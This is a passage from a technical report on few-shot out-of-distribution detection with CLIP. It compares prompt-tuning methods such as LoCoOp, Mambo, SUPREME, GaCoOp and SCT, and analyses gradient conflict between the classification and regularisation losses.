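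## Learning to detect unknown classes from a few labelled examples

Few-shot detectors learn from 1 to 16 labelled images of each known class and no images of unknown classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 to 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images. Most of these methods keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train only prompts or a few small layers. Because they have no examples of what to reject, many methods use parts of the known-class images, such as the lawn behind a boxer dog, as stand-ins for unknown classes.

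Training on far more images doesn't necessarily help. NPOS fine-tunes CLIP on the whole ImageNet training set, which raises accuracy on the known classes from 67% to 79%. Its developers reported an FPR95 of 37.93%, but Miyai and colleagues got 42.20% when they ran it, about the same as the 42.82% for MCM, which needs no training. They suspect that fine-tuning destroys some of what CLIP learned from its web images.

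### Why ordinary prompt tuning disappoints

With one labelled image per class, CoOp makes detection slightly worse. Its FPR95 with MCM's score is 44.81%, two points higher than untrained MCM's. Its classification accuracy also falls, from 67.0% to 66.2%.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the problem to image backgrounds. CoOp's loss pulls the text feature for "boxer" towards the vector of the whole training image. If the only training photograph shows a boxer on a lawn, the text feature also moves towards lawns, so an unknown animal on a lawn gets a higher score. More photographs should weaken this effect. With 16 photographs whose backgrounds were unrelated, the average background pull would be about a quarter as strong as with one photograph, while the boxer's pull would stay the same. In practice, the backgrounds would cancel less well because boxers often stand on lawns. With 16 images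 per class, CoOp's FPR95 falls to 36.83%.

The results on the separate OOD sets only partly fit this explanation. One-shot CoOp raised FPR95 by less than two points on both SUN and Places, although these sets consist of scenes and should be affected most if text features absorb backgrounds. It improved the result on Texture by seven points. It did the most harm on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, where FPR95 rose from 30.94% to 43.38%. Grass and leaves are common backgrounds too, which might explain some of this damage.

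### LoCoOp: using backgrounds as unknowns

LoCoOp adds OOD regularisation to CoOp, an extra loss that discourages confident predictions on the background. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

1. Take the local features of the image's 196 regions and project them into the space of the text features, as GL-MCM does.
2. Compute the probability of every known class for each region.
3. Mark a region as background if the image's true class is not among the region's K most probable classes. For ImageNet, K is 200 out of 1,000.
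4. Update the context vectors to classify the whole image correctly and to raise the entropy of the predictions on the marked regions.

The loss is

L = L_coop + 0.25 L_ood, with L_ood = −H(pᵣ) for a marked region r

where L_coop is CoOp's cross-entropy loss on the whole image and H(pᵣ) is the entropy of the region's class probabilities.

Suppose the classes are beagle, boxer and pug, and K is 1. In a photograph of a boxer, a patch of lawn gets probabilities of 0.7 for beagle, 0.2 for boxer and 0.1 for pug. LoCoOp marks the patch because boxer is not its top class. The patch's entropy is 0.80, out of a maximum of 1.10. The gradient of the entropy is -0.31 for the beagle logit, 0.16 for boxer and 0.15 for pug, so raising the entropy lowers the beagle logit and moves the text feature for "beagle" away from lawns.

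The loss only makes a background equally similar to every known class, although Miyai and colleagues describe the aim as making backgrounds dissimilar to all of them. Equal similarity is enough for MCM, because its score depends on how far the similarity to the top class is above the average.

The marking rule can also miss background regions. If the text feature for "boxer" already matches lawns, "boxer" will rank high for the lawn in a photograph of a boxer, and LoCoOp will not mark that region. Training must then correct the feature using photographs of other classes on lawns, where "boxer" scores high on the grass and the true class does not.

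The exact number of marked regions matters little. At K = 980, LoCoOp marks only about one region per image but still does much better than CoOp. At K = 0, it marks every region, including those that show the object, and detection gets worse. Marking regions with confident predictions also hurt detection, raising FPR95 from 28.66% to 36.38%, probably because such regions often show the object.

The next table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the four usual OOD sets, with ImageNet's classes as the known classes and ViT-B/16 as the encoder. The first row shows the untrained detectors.

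| Images per class | CoOp, MCM score | LoCoOp, MCM score | CoOp, GL-MCM score | LoCoOp, GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.82 | 42.82 | 35.47 | 35.47 |
| 1 | 44.81 | 40.17 | 36.58 | 33.52 |
| 2 | 41.85 | 38.89 | 36.91 | 32.30 |
| 4 | 40.39 | 36.95 | 33.82 | 29.61 |
| 8 | 38.52 | 36.00 | 31.80 | 28.20 |
| 16 | 36.83 | 33.98 | 30.67 | 28.66 |

LoCoOp beats CoOp in every row, but the choice of score makes a bigger difference than the new loss. With 16 images per class, switching CoOp from MCM to GL-MCM lowers FPR95 by 6.2 points, while adding LoCoOp's loss and keeping MCM lowers it by 2.9 points. Comparing LoCoOp using GL-MCM with CoOp using MCM would overstate the effect of the loss, because the difference would include the improvement from changing the score.

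LoCoOp's gains are better evidence for the background explanation than CoOp's failures are. With 16 images and GL-MCM, LoCoOp lowered FPR95 by 5.0 points on SUN and 3.6 on Places, the two scene datasets. FPR95 fell by less than a point on Texture and rose by 1.5 points on iNaturalist.

With the extra loss, training takes only about 1.4 times as long as CoOp's and needs 1.1 times as much memory. Miyai and colleagues also trained CoOp for 70 epochs instead of 50 to match this training time, and its results did not change.

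### Crops and negative prompts

Backgrounds are easy unknowns, since a patch of sky looks nothing like a boxer dog. ID-like looks for harder ones by cropping the training photographs. It treats the crops with low similarity to the known class as unknown and learns prompts that describe them. These crops may still contain some fur or part of a paw, so they can resemble the known class more than a patch of sky does.

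*Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) tested ID-like and LoCoOp with one image per class, each using its own score. Their average FPR95 was almost the same (34.72% for ID-like and 34.67% for LoCoOp), but the methods succeeded on different images.

| OOD set | ID-like, FPR95 (%) | LoCoOp, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
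| iNaturalist | 12.07 | 26.81 |
| SUN | 40.55 | 26.16 |
| Places | 47.94 | 35.18 |
| Texture | 38.34 | 50.53 |

ID-like does better on species and textures, and LoCoOp does better on scenes, roughly as one would expect from their stand-ins for unknown classes. But ID-like's result on Texture is uncertain, because its standard deviation over three runs was 13 points. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp had the lower average, 30.02% compared with ID-like's 32.12%.

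NegPrompt and LSN learn several negative prompts for each known class alongside the ordinary ones. Training pushes these negative prompts away from images of the known classes. At test time, an image that matches a negative prompt better than the class names probably belongs to an unknown class. However, many prompts could be far from the known images, and few of them may be close to the unknown images the model encounters.

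Published results for NegPrompt differ widely. In *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025) report an FPR95 of 23.01% with 16 images per class, which would make it one of the best few-shot methods. Sayem and Ibrahim measured 37.59% under nominally the same conditions, worse than untrained GL-MCM. The results differ most on iNaturalist, at 6.32% and 38.11% respectively. NegPrompt also seems to depend heavily on the encoder. With ResNet-50, Wang, Riddell and colleagues report 57.19% for NegPrompt and 34.45% for LoCoOp. LSN had an FPR95 of 51.47% in Sayem and Ibrahim's one-shot test, so one image per class is probably too few for this approach.

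A language model can make the initial negative prompts more specific. He et al. group similar classes, such as tiger, wolf, bear, leopard and lion, and prompt the model for visible features that distinguish each class from the others. Each class's negative prompts then state that the other classes' features are absent, as in "no striped fur" for the wolf. With N features per class, each of the five classes has N positive and 4N negative prompts. Training then adjusts a linear layer after each frozen encoder so that the wolf's negative prompts match wolf images better than tiger images. This should sharpen the boundaries between known classes, but it does not directly train the detector on anything outside them.

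### A prompt for the background

Learning negative prompts can take a lot of computation. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mambo, which learns a single extra prompt for backgrounds in general. The prompt consists of 64 context vectors without a class name, and the text encoder turns it into one background feature. In one-shot training, Local-Prompt, which learns negative prompts for regions of the image, took ten times as long as Mambo.

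LoCoOp relies on the class text features to find backgrounds, so it can mark the wrong regions when CLIP doesn't recognise the object. Mambo instead starts from each region's similarity bᵣ to the background feature, then corrects it with the class information:

bᵣ ← bᵣ · ((1 − p) + p · dᵣ)

Here p is the model's probability for the image's true class, and dᵣ runs from 0 for the region most similar to that class to 1 for the least similar. For an image of a boxer, the most boxer-like region keeps a tenth of its background similarity if p is 0.9 and seven tenths if p is 0.3. It keeps more when p is low because the model recognises the boxer less reliably in that image.

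Mambo marks a region as background if its corrected similarity exceeds

mean − (2p − 1) × standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the regions of the image. At p = 0.9, the threshold is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so Mambo marks most regions. At p = 0.3, it is 0.4 above the mean, so Mambo marks fewer. The loss on the marked regions is LoCoOp's, with weights that depend on p.

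The published formula for this loss doesn't by itself explain how the prompt learns what backgrounds look like. The background feature affects the loss only through the choice of regions, and the hard threshold used for that choice passes no gradient back.

In Cai and colleagues' tests, Mambo had an FPR95 of 30.38% with one image per class, compared with 34.05% for Local-Prompt. With 16 images, Local-Prompt was slightly better, at 24.88% compared with 25.31%. Local-Prompt also had a higher AUROC with 1, 2, 4 and 16 images, which contradicts Cai and colleagues' claim that Mambo achieves the best results in all settings. Mambo's main advantages are its shorter training and its lower FPR95 when examples are very scarce.

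At test time, Mambo's score weighs the background feature against the known classes in each region, so its 25.31% isn't directly comparable with LoCoOp's 29.01% in the same tests.

### Constraining the features to a subspace

Sayem and Ibrahim use the context vectors in another way. The 16 vectors span a subspace of at most 16 dimensions within the 512 dimensions of CLIP's features. Any local feature f splits into a part Pf inside this subspace and a part f − Pf at right angles to it. The method adds two losses:

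- for regions that LoCoOp's rule leaves unmarked, ‖f − Pf‖ / ‖f‖
- for regions that the rule marks as background, ‖Pf‖ / ‖f‖

Lowering these losses moves the subspace towards the features of known objects and away from those of backgrounds. For example, suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis of a plane and the feature f is (3, 4), which has length 5. The part of f inside the subspace has length 3 and the part outside has length 4. The loss would be 4/5 = 0.8 for an object region and 3/5 = 0.6 for a background region.

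It isn't obvious why this should help. The context vectors are inputs to the text encoder, while CLIP compares local features with the encoder's outputs. Both have 512 numbers, but the same position need not mean the same thing in both. A random 16-dimensional subspace would contain only about 3% of a feature's squared length, so at first the object features would probably lie almost entirely outside it. The losses depend on a connection between the two spaces that training has to create.

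Still, the losses improved every method that Sayem and Ibrahim tried. They used ViT-B/16, 16 images per class and the GL-MCM score throughout, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones.

| Method | FPR95 (%) | FPR95 with subspace losses (%) | AUROC (%) | AUROC with subspace losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 30.92 | 28.81 | 91.58 | 93.59 |
| LoCoOp | 30.02 | 27.72 | 93.14 | 93.51 |
| SCT | 28.23 | 25.47 | 93.16 | 94.07 |
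| OSPCoOp | 25.54 | 24.66 | 94.53 | 94.62 |

SCT is a version of LoCoOp that weights the two losses by the model's confidence. OSPCoOp uses a segmentation model and inpainting, which fills in parts of a picture, to create more informative stand-ins for unknown images.

The subspace losses add very little computation, whereas OSPCoOp takes five to six times as long to train as LoCoOp or SCT. SCT with the subspace losses comes within 0.1 points of OSPCoOp's FPR95 without the longer training, although OSPCoOp has a slightly higher AUROC.

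Most of these averages have a standard deviation of one to two points over three runs, so the smaller differences in FPR95 may be due to chance. LoCoOp's lead over CoOp is 0.9 points in these tests, less than half the lead in its developers' tests. With one image per class, the subspace losses lowered CoOp's FPR95 from 40.80% to 38.31%, but LoCoOp's only from 34.67% to 34.48%.

### Adding image prototypes

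All the methods above compare images with text. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate parts of the feature space (the "modality gap"). Wang, Riddell and colleagues argue that this gap causes some unknown images to be wrongly accepted as known, because an image can be close to a class's text feature without sharing its meaning. They add an image prototype for each class, which is the average vector of its labelled images. They then compute one MCM score with the text features and one with the prototypes, and average the two.

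They first tested this without training, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and prototypes built from all of those classes' training images. The table shows FPR95 (%).

| OOD set | Text features | Image prototypes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 18.13 | 26.06 | 14.76 |
| SUN | 36.45 | 39.25 | 30.28 |
| Places | 34.52 | 40.59 | 34.04 |
| Texture | 41.22 | 18.46 | 17.66 |
| Average | 32.58 | 31.09 | 24.18 |

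The combination clearly helps, but the modality gap may not be the reason. Comparing images only with image prototypes avoids the gap, but performed worse than using text on three of the four sets. A simpler explanation is that text and images provide different evidence. A class name gives little information about surfaces, and an average of photographs captures them better, which would explain the large gain on Texture.

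Wang, Riddell and colleagues also offer a theorem that adding the prototypes increases the expected gap between the scores of known and unknown images. Let D_text and D_image be the expected gaps with each kind of reference vector. The combined score is an average, so its gap is

(D_text + D_image) / 2

This is at least D_text only if D_image is at least D_text. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that, on average scores, image prototypes separate the two groups at least as well as text. A larger average gap doesn't guarantee a lower FPR95, because the scores may also become more spread out.

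The few-shot method SUPREME adds training to the image prototypes. It changes the prompt for each image, as the follow-up to CoOp does, and adds an estimate of how the training images are distributed. It also learns two linear maps, one from image vectors to text vectors and one for the reverse. The final score is the average of four MCM scores, which compare the image's original vector and its mapped version with both the text features and the image prototypes.

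With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, SUPREME reached an FPR95 of 20.70% and an AUROC of 95.38%. With the plain MCM score, its FPR95 was 26.02%, still about eight points lower than LoCoOp's 33.98% with the same score. Building the prototypes from all the training images instead of 16 per class lowered SUPREME's FPR95 only from 20.70% to 20.28%, so a few images per class seem to be enough to build them.

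SUPREME trains 567,842 parameters, about 70 times as many as CoOp, but its running time may matter more. Its prompts depend on the image, so the text encoder apparently has to process every class description again for each new image, although Wang, Riddell and colleagues say the method adds no overhead at test time because all test images share the same prototypes. Miyai and colleagues measured the effect of this repeated processing in the follow-up to CoOp, which took 149 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 2.59 milliseconds for LoCoOp with MCM.

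### What a few examples add

NegLabel, one of the best methods that need no labelled examples, adds 10,000 dictionary words to the class list. It has an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21% on the same test with the same encoder. None of the few-shot methods above comes close to this with one image per class. With 16 images per class, or 16,000 in total, most of them do about as well as NegLabel. Mambo, Local-Prompt and the best methods in the subspace comparison are within a point of it in FPR95, while LoCoOp is still about three points worse.

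SUPREME is the exception, with an FPR95 nearly five points below NegLabel's. With MCM's score instead of its own, it falls slightly behind NegLabel. Wang, Riddell and colleagues compare SUPREME with CLIPN and EOE, which use no labelled examples, but not with NegLabel, so the SUPREME and NegLabel results come from different research groups.

A detector can also combine labelled examples with extra words. Adding EOE's labels, which a language model proposes, to SUPREME lowered its FPR95 from 20.70% to 19.63%, but its AUROC also fell, from 95.38% to 94.93%, so the combination helps only at some thresholds.

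The labelled examples also improve classification, which NegLabel's extra words are not meant to do. With 16 images per class, CoOp, LoCoOp and SUPREME all reach about 72% accuracy on ImageNet, five points more than CLIP without this training. A user who already needs better classification also gets better detection with little extra effort. The detector's threshold should be set using images that were not used to train the prompt. Training images probably get unusually high scores, which would make the threshold too strict for new images.

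Training on a few examples can make detection worse when there are few known classes. In Ming and colleagues' harder test, with ten known classes and 20 partly related unknown ones, untrained MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00%. After training on four images per class, Cai and colleagues measured 15.67% for LoCoOp and 13.43% for Mambo. Forty images may be too few to learn a prompt from. With the known and unknown classes swapped, training helped, and FPR95 was 5.73% for LoCoOp and 4.60% for Mambo, compared with 12.91% for MCM. SUPREME beat MCM in both directions, with 4.10% and 3.60%, but it trained on 16 images per class.

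Results on OpenOOD, a benchmark with separate groups of near and far unknown classes, look more dramatic but are less reliable. On the far group, Wang, Riddell and colleagues report an FPR95 of 20.92% for SUPREME and 59.88% for LoCoOp. Cai and colleagues list the datasets in this group as iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O. LoCoOp's usual results on the first two are 16.05% and 42.28%, so its FPR95 on OpenImage-O would have to be an impossible 121% to average 59.88%. The LoCoOp run must have used different settings or data, which probably explains part of SUPREME's lead.

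On the near group, SUPREME's FPR95 was 71.44%, so even the strongest few-shot method here accepts about seven in ten images of closely related unknown classes when it accepts 95% of images of known classes.

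## Why classification and OOD regularisation pull against each other

LoCoOp trains one set of context vectors with two losses. The classification loss rewards a confident, correct prediction on the whole image, while the OOD regularisation loss rewards uncertain predictions on regions that LoCoOp marks as background. A training step that improves one loss can worsen the other. Two later methods, GaCoOp and SCT, are designed to reduce the harm from this conflict, and both report better detection than LoCoOp. However, neither paper measured how often the losses conflict. The usual explanation for the conflict also does not fit LoCoOp's formula very well.

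### What counts as a conflict

Let G_i be the gradient of the classification loss L_coop with respect to the context vectors, and G_o the gradient of the regularisation loss L_ood. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. A small step of size η against G_i changes L_ood by about

−η (G_i · G_o)

If the gradients of L_coop and L_ood have a negative dot product, a small gradient descent step on either loss raises the other. This is a gradient conflict, and it occurs exactly when the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees. The same test applies to any two losses, including those that compete when CLIP adapts to a stream containing unknown classes.

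The sign of the cosine between the two gradients does not show how serious a conflict is. LoCoOp's context has 8,192 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically around 0.01 or −0.01. Half of these pairs count as conflicts, even though a step along one gradient would barely affect the other loss. A useful measurement has to include the size of the cosine as well as its sign.

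### The two gradients at the logits

Let p_c be the probability of class c for the whole image, q_c its probability for a marked region, and H the entropy of the region's prediction. The gradients with respect to the logit of class c are:

- classification, for the image: p_c − 1 if c is the true class, and p_c otherwise
- regularisation, for the region: q_c (log q_c + H)

The second formula follows from L_ood = Σ q_i log q_i by the same chain-rule calculation as for TPT's entropy loss.

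A training step lowers logits with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one. The classification loss raises the true class's logit and lowers all the others. The regulariser lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above exp(−H) and raises the rest. Here exp(H) is roughly the number of classes over which the prediction is spread. If a region's probability is spread equally over 50 classes, exp(H) is 50 and the cut-off is 1/50.

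Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a similar effect in ordinary classifiers trained with a separate set of outlier images. A common loss for these outliers pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all N classes, so it raises the score of every class whose probability is below 1/N, even though the aim is to make the outlier look less like the known classes. Wu and colleagues call this a contradictory gradient. Because H is at most log N, LoCoOp's cut-off is at least 1/N, so for the same prediction its loss raises the scores of at least as many classes.

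LoCoOp cannot move the logits one at a time, since all the text features depend on the same context vectors. Let f be the image's vector and f_r the region's. Let J_c be the matrix that describes how the text feature of class c changes with each number in the context, and let y_c be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The chain rule gives

G_i = (1/τ) Σ_c (p_c − y_c) J_cᵀ f

G_o = (1/τ) Σ_c q_c (log q_c + H) J_cᵀ f_r

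The dot product of these two sums contains a term for every pair of classes, so a push on "beagle" in one region can affect "boxer" on the whole image. If each class had its own freely adjustable text feature, the terms for different classes would vanish, leaving

G_i · G_o = (f · f_r / τ²) Σ_c (p_c − y_c) q_c (log q_c + H)

with each G now covering the text features themselves. This simpler case helps to separate what the loss does to a class directly from what it does through the shared prompt.

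### Does the loss push objects away from their own class?

In *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gradient Aligned Context Optimization*, Tong, Song and Lai (2024) argue that there is almost no conflict when CLIP separates object and background correctly, but that regularisation harms classification when CLIP mistakes part of the object for background. In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show examples of this mistake in ImageNet photographs, where large parts of the marked "background" clearly belong to the object.

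The following derivation suggests that the loss usually pulls the text feature for "boxer" toward a boxer's flank rather than away from it. The derivation is this report's own, not a published result.

LoCoOp marks a region only if at least K classes have a higher probability there than the true class. The probabilities of these K classes and the true class sum to at most 1, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/(K + 1). The regulariser lowers a class's logit only if the class's probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the region's class probabilities. If exp(H) is at most K, this cut-off is at least 1/K, so the true class is below it and the regulariser raises its logit in that region.

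Suppose the patch in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7 for beagle, 0.2 for boxer and 0.1 for pug, shows the boxer's flank instead of the lawn. The gradient of L_ood is 0.31 for beagle, −0.16 for boxer and −0.15 for pug, so a step raises boxer and lowers beagle. Here exp(H) is 2.2 and K is 1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the probabilities for the whole image are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the classification gradient is 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, so a step on that loss also raises boxer and lowers beagle. The two gradients have opposite signs only for pug. The sum in the simplified dot product is 0.096, so with separate text features there would be no conflict, as long as the vectors of the flank and the whole image point in broadly similar directions.

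For ImageNet, K is 200, so the condition requires a prediction spread over the equivalent of at most 200 of the 1,000 classes. If the region's similarities to the classes follow a bell curve, this equivalent number of classes, exp(H), is about 1,000 × exp(−s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logits. It falls to 200 when s is about 1.8, which at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.018 in similarity. That value seems plausible because whole-image similarities mostly range from 0.1 to 0.3, but regions may behave differently.

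If the prediction is flatter than this, the regulariser can lower the true class's logit, but only slightly. The true class's probability is at most 1/201 and the entropy is at most log 1,000, so the gradient is at most (1/201) × log(1,000/201), or 0.008. LoCoOp multiplies this by 0.25, which reduces it to 0.002. In the example above, the classification loss raises the true class's logit on the whole image with a gradient of 0.3.

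### Where the harm can come from

The regulariser acts much more strongly on a region's most probable classes than on the true class. Suppose a region gives one wrong class a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest almost equally among the other 999. The entropy is then 4.82, and the gradient is 1.56 for the most probable class but only about −0.0016 for each of the others, including the true class.

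This can harm classes that resemble the true one. If the leading class is beagle and the region shows a boxer's flank, the step moves "beagle" away from short brown fur. The boxer photograph may become easier to classify, but CLIP becomes more likely to misclassify photographs of beagles. Comparing the two gradients within one batch will often miss this damage, because a batch of 32 images drawn from 1,000 classes has only about a 3% chance of containing a beagle.

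The shared prompt can cause harm even when both losses would raise the true class if they could adjust it separately. Suppose there are only two classes and the context is a single number v:

| | Boxer (true class) | Beagle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the whole image | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Change in the image's logit when v rises by 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability for the marked region | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in the region's logit when v rises by 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

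The classification gradient for v is −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.4, so a step raises v. At the region's logits, the regulariser's gradient is −0.22 for boxer and 0.22 for beagle, so a higher boxer logit would reduce its loss. But its gradient for v is −0.22 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.22, so a step lowers v and both logits with it. The region's prediction becomes more even because beagle's logit falls more than boxer's. On the whole image, however, boxer's logit falls twice as much as beagle's, so the correct prediction becomes less confident.

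Conflict can also mean that the regulariser is working. If the training photographs of beagles all show lawns, the classification loss pulls "beagle" towards lawns and the regulariser pushes it away. The gradients can then conflict even though LoCoOp has identified the background correctly, so Tong and colleagues' claim that correct separation leaves almost no conflict seems too strong.

Whatever its cause, the conflict does not lower accuracy much. The table compares LoCoOp with CoOp, which has no regulariser, on ImageNet classification. The four-image results come from Tong and colleagues and the others from Yu and colleagues.

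| Encoder | Images per class | CoOp, accuracy (%) | LoCoOp, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 68.83 | 69.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | 69.38 | 69.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 71.93 | 71.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 60.01 | 60.49 |

Accuracy falls by at most half a point and rises in two of the four comparisons. Conflict between the two objectives could still harm detection or stop both tasks from improving further, but resolving it would recover little lost accuracy in these comparisons.

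### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

GaCoOp, the method by Tong and colleagues, borrows its rule from ProGrad, which Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*. ProGrad addresses a different problem, CoOp's loss of accuracy during training. When CoOp trains on one photograph per class, its accuracy can peak early and then fall by up to 4%, ending below that of CLIP without prompt tuning. ProGrad compares the classification gradient with the gradient of a second loss, the KL divergence between the original and tuned predictions. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the classification gradient that would move the predictions away from CLIP's original ones. Zhu and colleagues report higher accuracy than CoOp on all 11 datasets, averaged over three runs.

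GaCoOp replaces the KL loss with LoCoOp's L_ood. At each step, it updates the context vectors with

- G_i, if G_i · G_o ≥ 0
- G_i − (G_i · G_o / ‖G_o‖²) G_o, if G_i · G_o < 0

The second line is a gradient projection. It removes the part of G_i that lies along G_o and keeps the part orthogonal to it.

Suppose G_i = (3, 1) and G_o = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5, so they conflict, and ‖G_o‖² is 5. The projected update is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). LoCoOp would instead use G_i + 0.25 G_o = (2.5, 1.25). A step of size η against each update has the following first-order effects:

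| Method | Update | Change in L_coop | Change in L_ood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | (3, 1) | −10η | +5η |
| LoCoOp | (2.5, 1.25) | −8.75η | +3.75η |
| GaCoOp | (1, 2) | −5η | 0 |

LoCoOp's step still raises the regularisation loss, because a weight of 0.25 is too small to offset the classification gradient. GaCoOp's step leaves the regularisation loss unchanged but reduces the classification loss less than LoCoOp's does. The regularisation loss is guaranteed to stay unchanged only for small steps and only on the current batch.

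The projected update is also a weighted sum, G_i + w G_o, with w = −G_i · G_o / ‖G_o‖². In the example, w is 1. GaCoOp can therefore be seen as LoCoOp with a weight recalculated at every step. When the two losses don't conflict, w is zero, so the regulariser has no effect and GaCoOp uses G_i alone, as CoOp does.

GaCoOp differs from ProGrad in where its second loss starts. If tuning starts from CLIP's ordinary prompt, ProGrad's second loss starts at its minimum, so keeping it from rising preserves what CLIP already does well. There is no reason to expect GaCoOp's second loss, L_ood, to start at its minimum. GaCoOp stops classification steps from increasing L_ood but never takes a step specifically to reduce it.

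GaCoOp's remedy also fits poorly with Tong and colleagues' diagnosis. If conflicts arise because LoCoOp has marked part of the object as background, G_o is the unreliable gradient. But GaCoOp treats G_o as the reference and removes part of the classification gradient, which comes from a correct label. The remedy makes more sense for conflicts like the beagles on lawns, where relying on the background lowers the classification loss.

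### What GaCoOp's results show

Tong and colleagues tested GaCoOp with ImageNet's classes as the known classes and the four usual OOD sets. The table gives their averages for ViT-B/16. Accuracy and training time are for four images per class.

| Method | FPR95, 1 image (%) | AUROC, 1 image (%) | FPR95, 4 images (%) | AUROC, 4 images (%) | Accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
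| CoOp | 44.81 | 90.03 | 40.39 | 90.92 | 69.38 | 1 h 13 min |
| LoCoOp | 40.17 | 91.53 | 36.95 | 92.01 | 69.19 | 1 h 21 min |
| ID-like | 31.78 | 93.47 | 30.07 | 93.68 | 68.99 | 23 h 51 min |
| GaCoOp | 29.59 | 92.90 | 29.40 | 93.12 | 69.63 | 1 h 48 min |

GaCoOp has the lowest FPR95 and the highest accuracy, but ID-like, which learns from crops of the training photographs, has a higher AUROC. GaCoOp trains about 13 times faster than ID-like.

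The comparison with LoCoOp is hard to interpret because Tong and colleagues do not state which score they used for GaCoOp. Their LoCoOp figures match those Miyai and colleagues published for the MCM score. With one image per class, LoCoOp's FPR95 is 40.17% with MCM but 33.52% with GL-MCM, which also uses individual image regions. GaCoOp's lead is 10.6 points if it used MCM and 3.9 points if it used GL-MCM.

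With four images per class, the choice of score could explain the whole improvement. Yu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 29.42% and an AUROC of 93.04% for LoCoOp with GL-MCM. GaCoOp's results are nearly the same, at 29.40% and 93.12%.

GaCoOp's one-shot FPR95 of 15.47% on iNaturalist suggests that it did use GL-MCM. In Miyai and colleagues' tests, switching from MCM to GL-MCM roughly halved FPR95 on this dataset, both without training and for one-shot CoOp. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the projection could also have lowered GaCoOp's FPR95.

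Accuracy does not depend on the detection score, so it gives a cleaner comparison. GaCoOp's lead over LoCoOp is 0.44 points with ViT-B/16, or 220 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. With ResNet-50, the lead is 0.01 points (60.50% against 60.49%). Tong and colleagues report no error bars, so it's unclear whether different training images would reverse these differences.

GaCoOp's one-shot lead over ID-like is also uncertain, because two measurements of ID-like differ by more than the claimed lead. The lead is 2.2 points of FPR95, but Yu and colleagues measured 34.72% for ID-like, 2.9 points worse than Tong and colleagues did. Sayem and Ibrahim's one-shot figures for ID-like are identical to Yu and colleagues' on every OOD set, so they probably come from the same runs and are not a third measurement.

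Tong and colleagues do not report how often G_i and G_o conflict or how large the angle between them is. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) illustrates why this matters. It applies PCGrad, an earlier method that projects both of two conflicting gradients, to models that both interpret and generate images. The gradients were nearly at right angles, so projection changed almost nothing and PCGrad behaved like ordinary joint training. With such gradients, GaCoOp would behave like CoOp, because it discards G_o instead of adding it. If GaCoOp's lead over CoOp is not just an effect of the score, conflicts must be fairly common and strong, but measuring them directly would be much better evidence.

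Projection can be partial. ProGrad's strength setting ranges from 0, which gives CoOp, to 1, which removes the whole conflicting part. Zhu and colleagues lowered it to 0.8 when they had 16 images per class. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a similar setting between 0 and 1. GaCoOp always uses full projection, and Tong and colleagues did not test weaker projection.

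### Weighting the losses by confidence

SCT, by Yu and colleagues, starts from the same problem of wrongly marked regions but responds differently. It reduces the influence of the regulariser on images that the model finds difficult. If p is the probability of the true class for the whole image, the loss is

L = (1 − p) L_coop + λ p L_ood

Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.4 when training with one image per class and to 0.2 with 16 images per class. At λ = 0.2, the classification loss has a weight of 0.7 and the regulariser a weight of 0.06 for an image with p = 0.3. For an image with p = 0.9, the weights are 0.10 and 0.18. Training therefore concentrates on classifying the difficult images and regularising the easy ones.

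SCT changes only how much each loss contributes. If its weights are treated as constants, the per-image gradients of the two losses conflict just as often as before, because positive weights cannot change the sign of a dot product. SCT still seems to fit the diagnosis better than GaCoOp's rule, because it weakens the regulariser where the marked regions are least reliable.

To test the diagnosis, Yu and colleagues first trained a prompt with LoCoOp on four images per class. They used this prompt to compute p for 64 other images per class, then built one training set from the images with the highest p and another from those with the lowest. LoCoOp was clearly worse at detection when trained on the low-p images than on the high-p ones.

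We would expect this if bad regions cause the harm, but a simpler explanation is that images with a low p may be blurred, unusual or even mislabelled, and therefore poor examples for learning the class itself. Training CoOp on the same two sets would help distinguish these explanations. If CoOp got worse by the same amount, the regulariser could not be the cause.

Yu and colleagues also tested the two weights separately. The first row for each number of images is LoCoOp, and the last is SCT.

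| Images per class | Loss weighted by confidence | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 34.94 | 91.75 | 69.03 |
| 1 | Classification only | 31.14 | 92.35 | 68.60 |
| 1 | Regularisation only | 31.90 | 91.74 | 68.70 |
| 1 | Both | 31.09 | 92.04 | 68.80 |
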